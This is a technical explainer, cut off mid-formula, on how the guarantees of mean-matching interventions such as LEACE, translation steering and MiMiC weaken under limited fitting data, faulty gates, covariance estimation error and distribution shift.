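# Mean-matching interventions with limited data and under distribution shift: how guarantees for concept erasure and steering weaken

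## What mean-matching interventions do and what they guarantee

A mean-matching intervention edits a machine-learning model's internal representations so that two groups of inputs have the same average representation. A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers at every layer, called a representation. Representations often encode properties that a developer would like to remove or control, such as the gender of the person in a biography or whether a comment is toxic. In concept erasure, researchers try to make such a property unreadable, usually for fairness or to test whether the model relies on it. In activation steering, they push the representations of one group towards those of another to change the model's behavior, for example to make it write less toxic text.

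Mean matching is appealing because of a theorem. If the two averages are exactly equal, no linear classifier can predict the property better than a fixed guess under any convex loss. But practitioners have to estimate the averages from a sample, and they then apply the edit to other inputs, sometimes of a different kind. The guarantee weakens at each step, for different reasons.

### Representations, group means and the mean gap

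A representation is the vector x of d numbers that encodes an input at some layer of a model; d is 768 in many mid-sized encoders. A binary concept is a label z that equals 1 for inputs with a given property and 0 for the rest. The average representations of these two groups are μ₁ and μ₀, and their difference δ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the mean gap. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each coordinate of x varies over all inputs and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together.

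Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give an example small enough to work by hand. It has four equally likely inputs in d = 2 dimensions. The two with the concept are at (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the two without it are at (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The group means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the mean gap is (0, 2). Over all four points, the first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The first coordinate alone doesn't predict the concept, since it is 1 or −1 equally often in both groups. But a linear classifier can use it together with the second coordinate. The score x₂ − x₁ is 1 for both points with the concept and −1 for both points without it, so it separates the groups.

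### Why equal means are the exact condition

The formal name for "no linear classifier can tell" is linear guardedness. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) introduced the notion of guardedness, and Belrose and colleagues extended it to a wider class of losses. An affine predictor outputs b + w·x for some weights w and offset b, and a constant predictor ignores x. A representation linearly guards a concept if, for every loss that is convex in the prediction, no affine predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant one. Such losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when the group means are equal.

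Equal means suffice because of convexity. Take any affine predictor and look at one group. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss in that group is at least the loss it would incur by giving every member the group's average prediction. Since the predictor is affine, that average prediction is just its output at the group mean. If both groups share the mean μ, the output is the same number in both:

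E[L(b + w·x, z)] ≥ E[L(b + w·μ_z, z)] = E[L(b + w·μ, z)]

The right-hand side is the loss of a constant predictor, so for every affine predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

For the converse, suppose that the best affine predictor under cross-entropy is constant. It then always outputs p, the share of inputs that have the concept, and no small change in the weights can lower the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to w, taken at w = 0, must therefore be zero. That derivative is E[(p − z)x], which equals −Cov(x, z). The covariance between representation and label is only a rescaled mean gap, as a post by the research group EleutherAI shows:

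Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)δ

When both groups are present, p(1 − p) is positive, so the derivative is zero only if δ is zero. Even a tiny gap between the means therefore breaks exact guardedness, because a classifier can beat the constant guess by tilting its weights slightly along δ. Once the means differ, the useful question is how much a classifier gains.

The restriction to convex losses matters because accuracy is not a convex loss. Neither is one minus the AUROC, where AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random input with the concept above a random input without it (0.5 is chance). Suppose representations have a single coordinate, x. Every input without the concept is at 0, while three quarters of those with it are at −1 and one quarter are at 3. Both means are 0, yet the rule "below −0.5" classifies seven eighths of a balanced sample correctly, and the score −x has an AUROC of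 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that some linear scores can still be informative under AUROC when the means are equal. It also covers the usual test, in which a researcher trains a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from the representation. If the probe is trained to the optimum of a strictly convex loss on data with equal means, it outputs a constant, so its AUROC on that data is exactly 0.5.

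### Three ways to match the means

Many edits equalise the means, including replacing every representation with zero, which also destroys all other information. Researchers therefore look for the edit that equalises the means with the smallest mean squared distance between old and new representations. That edit depends on the kind they permit.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the best single affine map for all inputs:

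r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all inputs, Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric square root of the covariance matrix, and Σ^(−1/2) is its inverse (a pseudoinverse if Σ is singular). P is the orthogonal projection onto Σ^(−1/2) Cov(x, z). From right to left, the formula centres the input and rescales it to whitened coordinates, in which the covariance is the identity matrix. P then picks out the component along the concept's direction, Σ^(1/2) converts that component back to the original coordinates, and the map subtracts it from x. Because Cov(x, z) is proportional to δ, the formula for a binary concept multiplies out to

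r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Every input moves along the mean gap, by an amount that depends on where it started.

In the four-point example, the whitened direction is (−1, 2)/√5, and LEACE subtracts x₂ − x₁ from the second coordinate. The points (1, 2) and (1, 0) both move to (1, 1), while (−1, 0) and (−1, −2) both move to (−1, −1), which leaves no information about the concept. The mean squared change is 1. Setting the second coordinate to zero would also equalise the means, but with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE changes the points less because it uses the first coordinate to rebuild part of the second. In the language model BERT, Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part of speech, a concept with 18 values, by removing 17 dimensions. An older iterative method removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still beat the majority guess afterwards.

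Readers comparing papers could misread the LEACE formula in *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024), which swaps Σ^(1/2) and its inverse because Σ^(1/2) there denotes the whitening matrix. Using the ordinary square root in that formula would still make the means equal, but the change would no longer be the smallest possible.

Steering permits a different kind of edit, one that alters a single group and leaves the other where it is. Singh and colleagues proved that the smallest affine edit of this kind that equalises the means is a plain shift, the mean-matching translation. To steer from z = 1 towards z = 0:

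s(x) = x + (μ₀ − μ₁) if z = 1, and s(x) = x if z = 0

In the example it moves (1, 2) to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (−1, −2), exactly onto the other group. That happens only because the two groups have the same shape. In general a translation keeps the spread and orientation of the group that it moves. Singh and colleagues therefore derived a further map, mean-and-covariance matching, which they call MiMiC. It sends each member of the steered group to

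s(x) = μ₀ + A(x − μ₁), with A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₀ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

where Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariance matrices within the two groups, both of full rank, and the square roots are ordinary ones. With a single coordinate, A is simply the ratio of the two standard deviations: the map stretches or shrinks the group until its spread fits. If both groups are Gaussian, the steered group ends up with the same distribution as the other.

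Singh and colleagues also proved that, after this map is applied, two members of the same group are on average as far apart as two members of different groups. In their test on short biographies, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender label after the intervention, which is the share expected by chance in a dataset where 52% of the biographies are male.

### Gates, and why an ordinary steering vector matches nothing

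Both steering maps apply to only one group, so the user needs a gate, a rule that decides which inputs belong to that group. For the biographies, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network that recognised gender with 96.8% accuracy. For text generation, they moved a hidden state whenever it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. This rule worked better than a trained classifier.

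Suppose the gate for the translation misses a share m of the group that should move and wrongly moves a share f of the other group. The remaining mean gap is then (m + f)δ, even with perfect knowledge of μ₁ and μ₀. With balanced groups, a gate that is 96.8% accurate leaves 6.4% of the gap.

A perfect gate also has a drawback, because an edit that depends on the true label can add information about that label to the representation. Suppose inputs without the concept take the values 0 and 1 equally often, while inputs with it take 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. The means are 0.5 and 0.75. Shifting the second group down by 0.25 equalises them, but that group's values are now −0.25 and 0.75, which the first group never takes, so each value reveals the label. EleutherAI gave a similar warning about an eraser that uses the true labels. For a binary concept, this eraser differs from the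 translation only by a constant shift of all inputs. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the erased data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. LEACE does not use the label of the input it edits, so it cannot add information about the concept.

Most activation steering is ungated. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) defines the standard method as multiplying the difference between the group means by a chosen strength and adding the result to every representation. Both means move by the same vector, so the gap between them doesn't change. Every other difference between the groups also remains, because a classifier can subtract the vector. Since ordinary steering doesn't match the means, the guardedness theorem doesn't apply to it. It may well still change the model's output, because the later layers keep their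 old weights but receive shifted inputs.

The same article describes another form of steering that does match the means, by removing each representation's component along the steering direction instead of adding a fixed vector. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that this projection coincides with LEACE when the data have mean zero and identity covariance. For other data, projecting out the normalised mean gap still equalises the means, though with a larger edit than necessary.

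### What the guarantee leaves out

Nonlinear classifiers can still recover a concept when the group means are equal. Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of the plane. The clusters around (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the concept, and those around (1, −1) and (−1, 1) lack it. Both group means are at the origin, so the representation is linearly guarded, but the sign of x₁x₂ reveals the group. Very little nonlinearity is needed to exploit this pattern, since a four-class classifier with linear scores can identify the quadrant and a second linear classifier can predict the concept from the result. Ravfogel and colleagues tried such two-stage classifiers on BERT representations of biographies from which an earlier linear method had erased gender, and with four to eight intermediate classes they recovered gender perfectly.

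Matching covariances as well partly fixes this problem. The equal-means theorem also applies when the features are the coordinates and all their pairwise products, so after exact mean-and-covariance matching, no quadratic predictor beats a constant either. More flexible predictors still can. For example, if the four clusters are tight, MiMiC squashes the steered pair together and stretches the noise inside them until the covariances agree. This turns the pair into one long cloud, while the other group still consists of two separate clusters.

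Guardedness also doesn't guarantee any particular change in behaviour. Singh and colleagues point out that a model that can no longer tell toxic from non-toxic text won't necessarily write only non-toxic text, and might even write more toxic text. Erasure can have large effects, but the theorem doesn't predict what they will be. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions made no difference.

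Their fairness experiment better shows the limits of erasure. They erased gender from BERT representations of biographies and measured the gap in a profession classifier's true positive rates between men and women in the same job. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the erased representations. Guardedness equalises the overall means for men and women, but their representations can still differ within a profession.

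### The population, the fitting data and new inputs

Everything proved so far concerns a population, the full distribution of inputs, with its true means and covariances. In practice, these are estimated from a sample, the fitting data. Ravfogel and colleagues define guardedness separately for a population and a finite dataset, and they left bounds for the finite case to future work. More powerful erasers have the same problem. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that its method hides a concept even from nonlinear classifiers if it meets certain population-level conditions, but notes that training on a finite sample may not meet them.

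LEACE makes the group means equal on the fitting data whatever the sample size, even with only twenty examples. A linear probe will therefore score at chance on those examples, so its score there is no evidence of successful erasure. Users care about unseen inputs, where the guarantee can fall short in three ways.

Estimation error is the difference between the sample's means and covariances and the true ones. It leaves a residual mean gap in the population, which shrinks as the amount of fitting data grows. The gap can be seen on held-out data, which are new inputs from the same distribution as the fitting data.

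Distribution shift is a difference between the population that the fitting data represent and the one on which the intervention is used. Tests on held-out data from the first population will miss this difference, which remains however much of that data is used for fitting. Singh and colleagues probably encountered such a shift when they fitted their toxicity maps to the representation of the last token (word or word piece) of complete sentences, then applied them at every step of text generation. They suggest this mismatch as a possible reason why their maps performed worse than the best detoxification methods.

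Nonlinear leakage is the information about a concept that a nonlinear classifier can still recover after the intervention. It can remain even with perfect estimates and an unchanged population, because matching the means does not prevent it.

In experiments by He and colleagues on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, small neural networks recovered much more information about erased attributes than linear classifiers did. The experiments used LEACE to erase facial attributes from the representations of four image models, and averaged the results for each model over 85 pairs of attributes. On the fitting data, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time. On photographs of people outside the fitting data, linear classifiers reached 0.538 to 0.554, a small excess of the kind that estimation error produces. Small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903 on the same photographs.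 All the photographs come from one collection split at random by person, so these figures don't include the effect of a distribution shift.

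## How errors in the estimated means leave a gap on new data

### Why the fitting data always pass

The proofs about equal means hold for any distribution with finite means, including the one that gives each of a sample's n points probability 1/n. Fitting LEACE to a sample therefore makes the guarantee hold exactly on that sample, with sample means in place of the true ones.

That is why a linear probe trained to the optimum on these points outputs a constant and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The probes that He and colleagues trained weighted the two groups equally and penalised large weights, but neither changes this result, because reweighting the groups doesn't move their means and the penalty only favours a constant score.

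All of this holds for any population distribution, so the probe would score 0.5 even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

*LEACE* also proves that an affine map r(x) = Mx + c linearly guards a concept exactly when M sends the covariance between representation and label to zero. For a binary concept, M must therefore send the population mean gap δ to zero. But the fitted LEACE map (with a covariance matrix of full rank) sends only one direction to zero, the direction of the sample mean gap δ̂. It guards the concept in the population that new inputs come from only if δ̂ points exactly along δ, which practically never happens with continuous data.

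For example, suppose the true gap is (2, 0), the sample gap δ̂ is (2.1, 0.3), and the covariance within each group is the identity. LEACE removes the direction of δ̂, which leaves (0.04, −0.28) of the true gap. The length of this remainder, 0.28, comes almost entirely from the error of 0.3 perpendicular to the true gap. The error of 0.1 along the true gap hardly matters, because it mostly changes the length of δ̂, and erasure uses only the direction. Translation also uses the length. It subtracts (2.1, 0.3) from one group and leaves a gap of (−0.1, −0.3).

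### The size of the remaining gap

He and colleagues estimate the size of the remainder in d dimensions with what they call an order-of-magnitude argument. They work in whitened coordinates, which here means that the covariance within each group is roughly the identity. Treating that covariance as known isolates the error in the means.

Let n be the number of fitting examples and p the share with the concept. The sample gap is the true gap plus noise:

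δ̂ = δ + ξ

Each coordinate has variance 1 within a group. The average of the np examples with the concept therefore has variance 1/(np) in each coordinate, and the average of the others has variance 1/(n(1 − p)). The two errors are independent, so their variances add up, and each coordinate of ξ has variance

1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)) = 1/(np(1 − p))

In these coordinates, LEACE is an ordinary orthogonal projection. Write P̂ for the projection onto δ̂, the direction that the eraser removes, and I for the identity matrix. The population's gap after erasure is (I − P̂)δ. Since δ = δ̂ − ξ and the eraser sends δ̂ to zero,

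(I − P̂)δ = −(I − P̂)ξ

So the residual mean gap is the sampling noise itself, apart from its component along δ̂. If the concept is strong, meaning that δ is much longer than ξ, then δ̂ points nearly along δ and the projection removes about one of the noise's d coordinates. The other d − 1 remain, each with variance 1/(np(1 − p)), and the squared length of the residual gap is about

(d − 1)/(np(1 − p))

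The average residual does not depend on the strength of the concept. If the sample size and group shares are the same, a concept with a gap of five standard deviations leaves the same residual, on average, as one with a gap of three.

The residual grows with the number of dimensions because every coordinate contributes its own error. It also depends heavily on the size of the rarer group. When p is small, np(1 − p) is close to np, the number of examples with the concept, so collecting more examples without the concept hardly reduces the residual.

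### How much a classifier can gain

To express the residual as leakage, suppose that both groups are Gaussian and that a classifier scores inputs along the residual gap. Within each group the scores have variance 1, and the group averages differ by the gap's length g. Draw one input from each group. The difference between their scores is normal with mean g and variance 2, so the input with the concept scores higher with probability Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Inserting the residual gives the reference value of He and colleagues:

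AUROC = Φ(√((d − 1)/(2np(1 − p))))

For d = 768 and 10,000 balanced examples, this is about 0.65. If only a tenth of the 10,000 examples have the concept, it rises to 0.74. With those 1,000 positive examples and unlimited negative ones, it would still be 0.73. A balanced sample of 100,000 lowers it to 0.55, but reaching 0.51 would take about 2.4 million examples. It falls slowly because g shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

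A trained attacker usually does worse than this, because it has to estimate the direction of the residual gap from its own labelled examples. A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, suggests how much worse. Suppose the attacker is given the true covariance and uses the difference between its own two sample means as its direction. If it has as many examples as the eraser had, the sampling error in that difference is about as long as the residual gap, and the attacker captures only 1/√2 of the gap. The 0.65 in the first example then becomes 0.61. With a quarter as many examples, roughly the ratio in the experiments of He and colleagues, it becomes 0.57.

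More data also helps the attacker, so a small test set for leakage can make an eraser look safer than it is. An attacker may also already know δ, having measured it precisely on a very large set of unerased representations. Applied to the erased representations, the score δ·x equals the original representation's component along (I − P̂)δ, up to scale and a constant, so it attains the full reference value. An accurate concept classifier trained before erasure can therefore be a better test of erasure than a new one trained on a few erased examples.

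A linear score not designed to detect the concept gains much less. If its direction is orthogonal to δ, it picks up only one coordinate of the noise. For 10,000 balanced examples, the score's typical gap is 0.02 standard deviations, or an AUROC of about 0.506.

These values also depend on the examples being independent. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person, and photographs of one person resemble each other, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of photographs. He et al. fitted each eraser to roughly 93,000 photographs. For that number, the formula gives 0.55 for an attribute that half the photographs share and 0.58 for one that a tenth share, close to the 0.538 to 0.554 that linear classifiers reached on new people. *LEACE* fitted its part-of-speech erasers for language models to far more data, about 4.2 million tokens. For LLaMA 7B, whose representations have 4,096 dimensions,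 the formula gives 0.53 for a tag that covers a tenth of the tokens. Neighbouring tokens are not independent either, so the true figure is probably higher.

The reference value can also be far too high. He and colleagues apply their argument within subgroups, for an eraser that matches the means separately for patients with and without a diagnosis. Their fitting data contained only about 100 chest radiographs that showed a chest tube but no collapsed lung. With 768 dimensions, the strong-concept formula would give a squared residual of about 7.7 and a reference AUROC of 0.975. But projecting a vector can't make it longer, so erasure can't leave a squared gap of 7.7 unless the original squared gap was at least that large. The formula therefore doesn't apply to a sample this small unless the original gap is very large.

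### Weak concepts, and how translation can widen the gap

The following calculation extends the argument to weak concepts under the same assumptions; it does not come from He and colleagues. Let

s = d/(np(1 − p))

be the expected squared length of the noise ξ. In many dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any fixed one, so δ·ξ is close to zero. It follows that δ·δ̂ is about |δ|², while |δ̂|² is about |δ|² + s. By Pythagoras, the squared gap after erasure is the original squared gap minus the part along δ̂:

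|δ|² − (δ·δ̂)²/|δ̂|² ≈ |δ|² − |δ|⁴/(|δ|² + s) = |δ|²s/(|δ|² + s)

When |δ|² is much larger than s, this is close to s, which agrees with the earlier result apart from the difference between d and d − 1. When |δ|² is much smaller than s, it is close to |δ|². The eraser then removes a direction that has little to do with the concept, so almost all of the original gap remains, though the eraser never makes the gap larger.

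Translation has no such limit. It subtracts δ̂ from every member of the steered group, so with a perfect gate the new gap is δ − δ̂ = −ξ. The expected squared length of this gap is s, no matter how weak the concept was.

For 10,000 balanced examples in 768 dimensions, s is 0.307. The table compares concepts of three strengths. The brackets show the AUROC of the best linear score for Gaussian groups.

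| Squared gap before | After erasure | After translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (0.59) | 0.075 (0.58) | 0.307 (0.65) |
| 1 (0.76) | 0.235 (0.63) | 0.307 (0.65) |
| 4 (0.92) | 0.285 (0.65) | 0.307 (0.65) |

For the weakest concept, translation triples the squared gap and makes the groups easier to tell apart. Translation widens the gap whenever s exceeds |δ|², that is, when n is below d/(p(1 − p)|δ|²). With balanced groups and 768 dimensions, this threshold is about 3,100 examples for an original squared gap of 1 and 31,000 for one of 0.1.

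The two methods differ because erasure adjusts how far it moves the groups. It leaves a gap of δ − cδ̂, where c = δ·δ̂/|δ̂|² is the value that makes the gap smallest. LEACE achieves this without computing c in advance, because it removes each new input's component along δ̂, and these components differ between the groups by cδ̂ on average. Translation always shifts by the full δ̂ (c = 1). For the weakest concept in the table, the best value of c is about 0.25, so adding only a quarter of the steering vector would leave the same small gap as erasure.

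A user could estimate that multiple from the data. On average, the squared sample gap |δ̂|² equals |δ|² + s, so subtracting s gives an estimate of |δ|². If |δ̂|² is 0.407 and s is 0.307, the estimate is 0.1, and the multiple is 0.1/0.407, or about a quarter. Without the subtraction, the squared length of the steering vector would overstate the concept's squared strength by a factor of about four.

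The gap left after translation also points in a different direction. It is the noise vector ξ, which is nearly orthogonal to δ, so measuring along the true concept direction δ, which worked so well against erasure, detects almost none of it. Translation has matched the means closely along δ but has added a random shift along the other directions. Whether that shift matters depends on how the later layers, or an attacker who can learn the shift, use those directions.

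Mean-and-covariance matching also has this error, because it corrects the steered group's covariance but still maps one sample mean to another. If the covariances are known exactly, its expected squared residual is again s, in coordinates that whiten the target group.

### What a faulty gate adds

The results for translation assume a gate that always recognises the steered group. The opening section stated that a gate with miss rate m and false-alarm rate f leaves a fraction m + f of the gap. To derive this, consider how far each group's mean moves when the translation uses the true gap δ. A share 1 − m of the group with the concept moves by −δ, so that group's mean moves by −(1 − m)δ. A share f of the other group moves by the same vector, so its mean moves by −fδ. The new gap is

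δ − (1 − m)δ + fδ = (m + f)δ

Every input that the gate selects moves by the same vector, so the gap between the group means depends only on the share of each group that the gate selects, not on which inputs it gets wrong. This holds even though a real gate probably makes most of its mistakes on inputs that resemble the other group. Under mean-and-covariance matching, it does matter which inputs the gate gets wrong, because different inputs move by different amounts.

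Accuracy alone doesn't determine m + f when the groups differ in size. Suppose a gate is 96.8% accurate, like the gender classifier of Singh and colleagues, and only a tenth of the inputs have the concept. If all the gate's errors are misses, it misses 32% of the inputs with the concept, and 32% of the gap remains. If all its errors are false alarms, only 3.6% remains. When the groups are the same size, a miss and a false alarm add equally to m + f.

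For text generation, Singh and colleagues moved a hidden state only if it was closer to the toxic mean. This rule can misclassify many states when the concept is weak. For Gaussian groups in whitened coordinates whose means differ by δ, the midpoint lies |δ|/2 from each mean, so both error rates equal Φ(−|δ|/2) even when the means are known exactly. If the means are two standard deviations apart, the two rates add up to 0.32. If the squared gap is 0.1, they add up to 0.87, and moving the states classified as toxic removes only 13% of the gap. These figures are for idealised groups, not the toxicity data.

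With an estimated gap, gate errors and sampling noise combine. The same derivation, with δ̂ in place of δ for the shift, gives a new gap of

(m + f)δ − (1 − m − f)ξ

and an expected squared length of

(m + f)²|δ|² + (1 − m − f)²s

Only the second term, the noise term, shrinks with more data for estimating the means. For a squared gap of 4 and a balanced gate with 96.8% accuracy, the gate's term is 0.016. At 10,000 examples the noise term is 0.269, so improving the gate would help very little. The two terms become equal at about 164,000 examples, and beyond that the gate's term is larger.

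The formula also implies that, for weak concepts, a faulty gate can leave a smaller mean gap than a perfect one, because it reduces the average shift in the same way as a shorter steering vector. Deliberately shortening the vector is a better way to get this effect, since it treats all members of the steered group alike.

### How many examples are enough

The calculations so far give typical sizes under convenient assumptions. *Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound that holds with high probability for a related method. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses vectors of d numbers to k numbers while keeping as much of their variance as possible. The fair version always discards the direction of the mean gap and can optionally discard some of the directions in which the groups' second moments (the averages of xxᵀ) differ most. According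 to *LEACE*, an earlier form of fair PCA also achieves linear guardedness with suitable settings, so the two lines of work share a basic condition.

Lee and colleagues call a family of distributions "probably approximately fair and optimal" learnable if some algorithm can meet two conditions, with any required probability below 1, once it has enough independent examples:

- The compressed data keep almost as much variance as the best compression that discards the unwanted directions exactly. The permitted shortfall is ε_o.
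- The directions that the algorithm keeps barely overlap with the unwanted ones. The largest cosine between a kept direction and an unwanted one is at most ε_f.

The mean gap lies among the unwanted directions, so the second condition limits its length after compression to ε_f times the original length. If ε_f is 0.1, at most a tenth of the gap remains.

Their theorem gives a sufficient number of examples for an algorithm that reads the data as a stream and never stores the full covariance matrix. The number is a sum of several terms. The one that comes from estimating the mean gap is, up to constants and logarithms,

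σ²/(p_min · g_min² · η²)

Here σ measures how far inputs typically lie from their group mean, and p_min is a lower bound on the rarer group's share. g_min is a lower bound on the length of the mean gap, excluding any part that lies in the other discarded directions. The tolerance η is at most of the order of ε_f, and smaller if needed to meet the variance target or the required probability. An error in the discarded directions also makes the choice of kept directions worse, so estimating the mean gap accurately helps meet both conditions.

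The proof first shows that, with high probability, the error in the estimated gap has length at most a constant times σ/√(n·p_min), up to a logarithmic factor. The size of each group in the sample is random, so Lee and colleagues bound the error for every possible division of the examples between the groups and average over the divisions. They then use this error to bound the angle between the estimated and true gaps. If an estimate of a vector is off by e, and e is at most half the vector's length, the sine of the angle between the estimate and the vector is at most √2·e divided by that length. The error must therefore be smaller than about g_min·η. Solving for n gives the term above.

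Halving the rarer group's share doubles the number of examples required, because half as many examples come from that group. The requirement grows without limit as the share approaches zero. Halving the gap between the means quadruples the requirement, because the same error turns a shorter vector through a larger angle. Halving the tolerance also quadruples it, because the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

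The simpler calculation leads to almost the same expression. For whitened Gaussian data, a typical point lies about √d from its group mean, so σ² is of the order of d. The squared sine of the angle between δ̂ and δ is about s/|δ|² for a strong concept. Requiring this to be at most η² gives n ≥ d/(p(1 − p)|δ|²η²). The theorem assumes less about the shape of the data, but it is less useful for choosing a sample size because it leaves the constants unspecified. Its condition is also only sufficient, so fewer examples may be enough.

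The theorem requires more data for a small gap, whereas the residual of He and colleagues does not depend on the gap. Both results can hold because the theorem limits the fraction of the gap that remains, while leakage depends on the absolute size of the remaining gap. By the weak-concept formula, for balanced groups in 768 dimensions, reducing the gap to a tenth of its original length takes about 76,000 examples if the squared gap is 4, and about 3 million if it is 0.1. In the first case, the best linear score for Gaussian groups then has an AUROC of 0.56. The weaker concept reaches the same level of leakage with only about 46,000 examples.

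## What errors in the estimated covariances change

The calculation of the residual gap's size treated the covariance as known. In practice, the covariance is estimated from the same fitting data as the means, and it has far more entries to estimate. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, or 295,296 when d is 768.

How much these errors matter depends on the method. LEACE uses the covariance only to decide how to alter the representation. Mean-and-covariance matching also tries to make the covariances equal, so a wrong estimate leaves a difference between them that quadratic classifiers can use.

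### LEACE works with any covariance matrix

Take the LEACE formula with sample means, and replace Σ with any positive definite matrix M:

r(x) = x − δ̂ · [δ̂ᵀM⁻¹(x − μ̂)] / [δ̂ᵀM⁻¹δ̂]

The denominator is positive because M is positive definite. The gap between the sample means after erasure is

r(μ̂₁) − r(μ̂₀) = δ̂ − δ̂ · [δ̂ᵀM⁻¹δ̂] / [δ̂ᵀM⁻¹δ̂]

= δ̂ − δ̂

= 0

M cancels, so the eraser guards the concept on the fitting data even if M is a terrible estimate of the covariance.

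Leakage on new data also doesn't depend on the matrix if δ̂ stays the same. Suppose two erasers use the same δ̂ but different matrices, M and M′. Each eraser moves an input only along δ̂, and its output doesn't depend on the input's position along δ̂. Applying the second eraser to the first one's output therefore gives the same result as applying it to the original input, and vice versa. This means an affine map converts either erased version into the other, so they contain the same information. The best linear classifier does equally well on both, as does the best quadratic one, whatever population the inputs come from. A probe that penalises large weights might score slightly differently, because the two versions are scaled differently.

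A poor M makes the reconstruction less accurate. In the four-point example, the true covariance gave a mean squared change of 1. Using the identity matrix as M sets the second coordinate to zero, which doubles the change to 2. With the average of Σ and 1.5 times the identity as M, LEACE subtracts x₂ − 0.4x₁ from the second coordinate, and the change is 1.36. *LEACE* includes a comparison with SAL, an older method that ignores correlations between the coordinates. SAL also guards the concept but does more damage.

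For Gaussian data, a calculation borrowed from linear regression shows how much damage to expect from a small sample. LEACE in effect predicts the component along the concept's direction from the other d − 1 coordinates and keeps the predicted part. With few examples, this regression overfits. Part of each input's shift is the average shift of its group, which erasure requires. The rest varies within the group, and using the sample covariance instead of the true one multiplies its mean square by about

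1 + (d − 1)/(n − d − 2)

For d = 768, this factor is 1.08 at 10,000 examples, 2 at 1,536 examples (twice the number of dimensions), and 4.3 at 1,000.

A linear probe can't detect this damage. The documentation of EleutherAI's LEACE library, PyPI's *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, has an example with 2,048 points in 128 dimensions. A logistic regression has at least one coefficient above 0.1 before erasure, and none above 0.0001 when refitted to the same points afterwards. The eraser would pass this test with any M. To check the covariance estimate, a user can instead measure how far the eraser moves held-out inputs.

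Some edits avoid errors in the estimated covariance of the representations because they don't use it. Mean-matching translation uses only the two means, and EleutherAI's eraser for known labels uses the covariance between representation and label.

### Covariance matching turns the error into leakage

Mean-and-covariance matching multiplies the centred representations of the steered group by a matrix A, which depends on both groups' covariances. When these covariances are estimated, the match is exact on the fitting data, and a quadratic probe trained on that data detects no difference between the groups. On new data, the steered group's covariance differs slightly from the target group's.

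A rough calculation, which doesn't come from a paper, shows how large this difference can be. Suppose both groups are Gaussian and have the identity as their true covariance, so there is nothing to correct. Call the errors in the two sample covariances E₁ and E₀. When these are small, the fitted map gives the steered group a covariance of about I + E, with E = E₀ − E₁. The best quadratic score is then xᵀEx. Its mean differs between the groups by tr(E²), the sum of the squared entries of E, and its variance within a group is about 2tr(E²). In standard deviations, the squared gap between the groups' scores is therefore tr(E²)/2. Averaged over samples, this equals

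[d(d + 1)/2] / (np(1 − p))

The corresponding expression for the means was d/(np(1 − p)). The expression for the covariances replaces d, the number of means to estimate, with the number of covariance entries, which is about 384 times as large for d = 768. For balanced groups, the table shows the AUROC of the best linear score, considering only errors in the means, and of the best quadratic score, considering only errors in the covariances.

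| Fitting examples | Best linear score | Best quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.505 | 0.60 |

A plain translation would have left the quadratic score at 0.5 here, because the covariances were already equal. Real groups usually differ in covariance, so matching their covariances removes a true difference but adds a random one from estimation error. Matching reduces quadratic leakage only if the true difference is larger.

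The quadratic column assumes the attacker knows E. An attacker who has to learn E from labelled examples needs many of them, but the signal can be strong enough to learn from. With 100,000 examples each for the attacker and the intervention, the AUROC is still about 0.96.

### A bound for the estimated map

The matrix A also appears in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the least cost. Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2020), in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, proved how quickly the estimated map approaches the true one. They wanted to adapt classifiers to new domains, but their map has the same formula as mean-and-covariance matching. In the notation used here, with n₁ examples from the steered group and n₀ from the target group, the theorem has these conditions:

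- Both groups are sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution of suitable width.
- All eigenvalues of Σ₁ and Σ₀, the variances along their principal axes, lie between two fixed positive constants c and C.
- n₁ is at least d, and n₀ is at least a constant times the effective rank of Σ₀.

The effective rank of a covariance matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest:

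R(Σ) = tr(Σ)/λ_max

If a covariance matrix has eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, its effective rank is 8/4 = 2. If all five eigenvalues are equal, the effective rank is 5.

For any t > 0, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) − 1/n₁, the average distance between where the true map and the estimated map send a member of the steered group is at most a constant times

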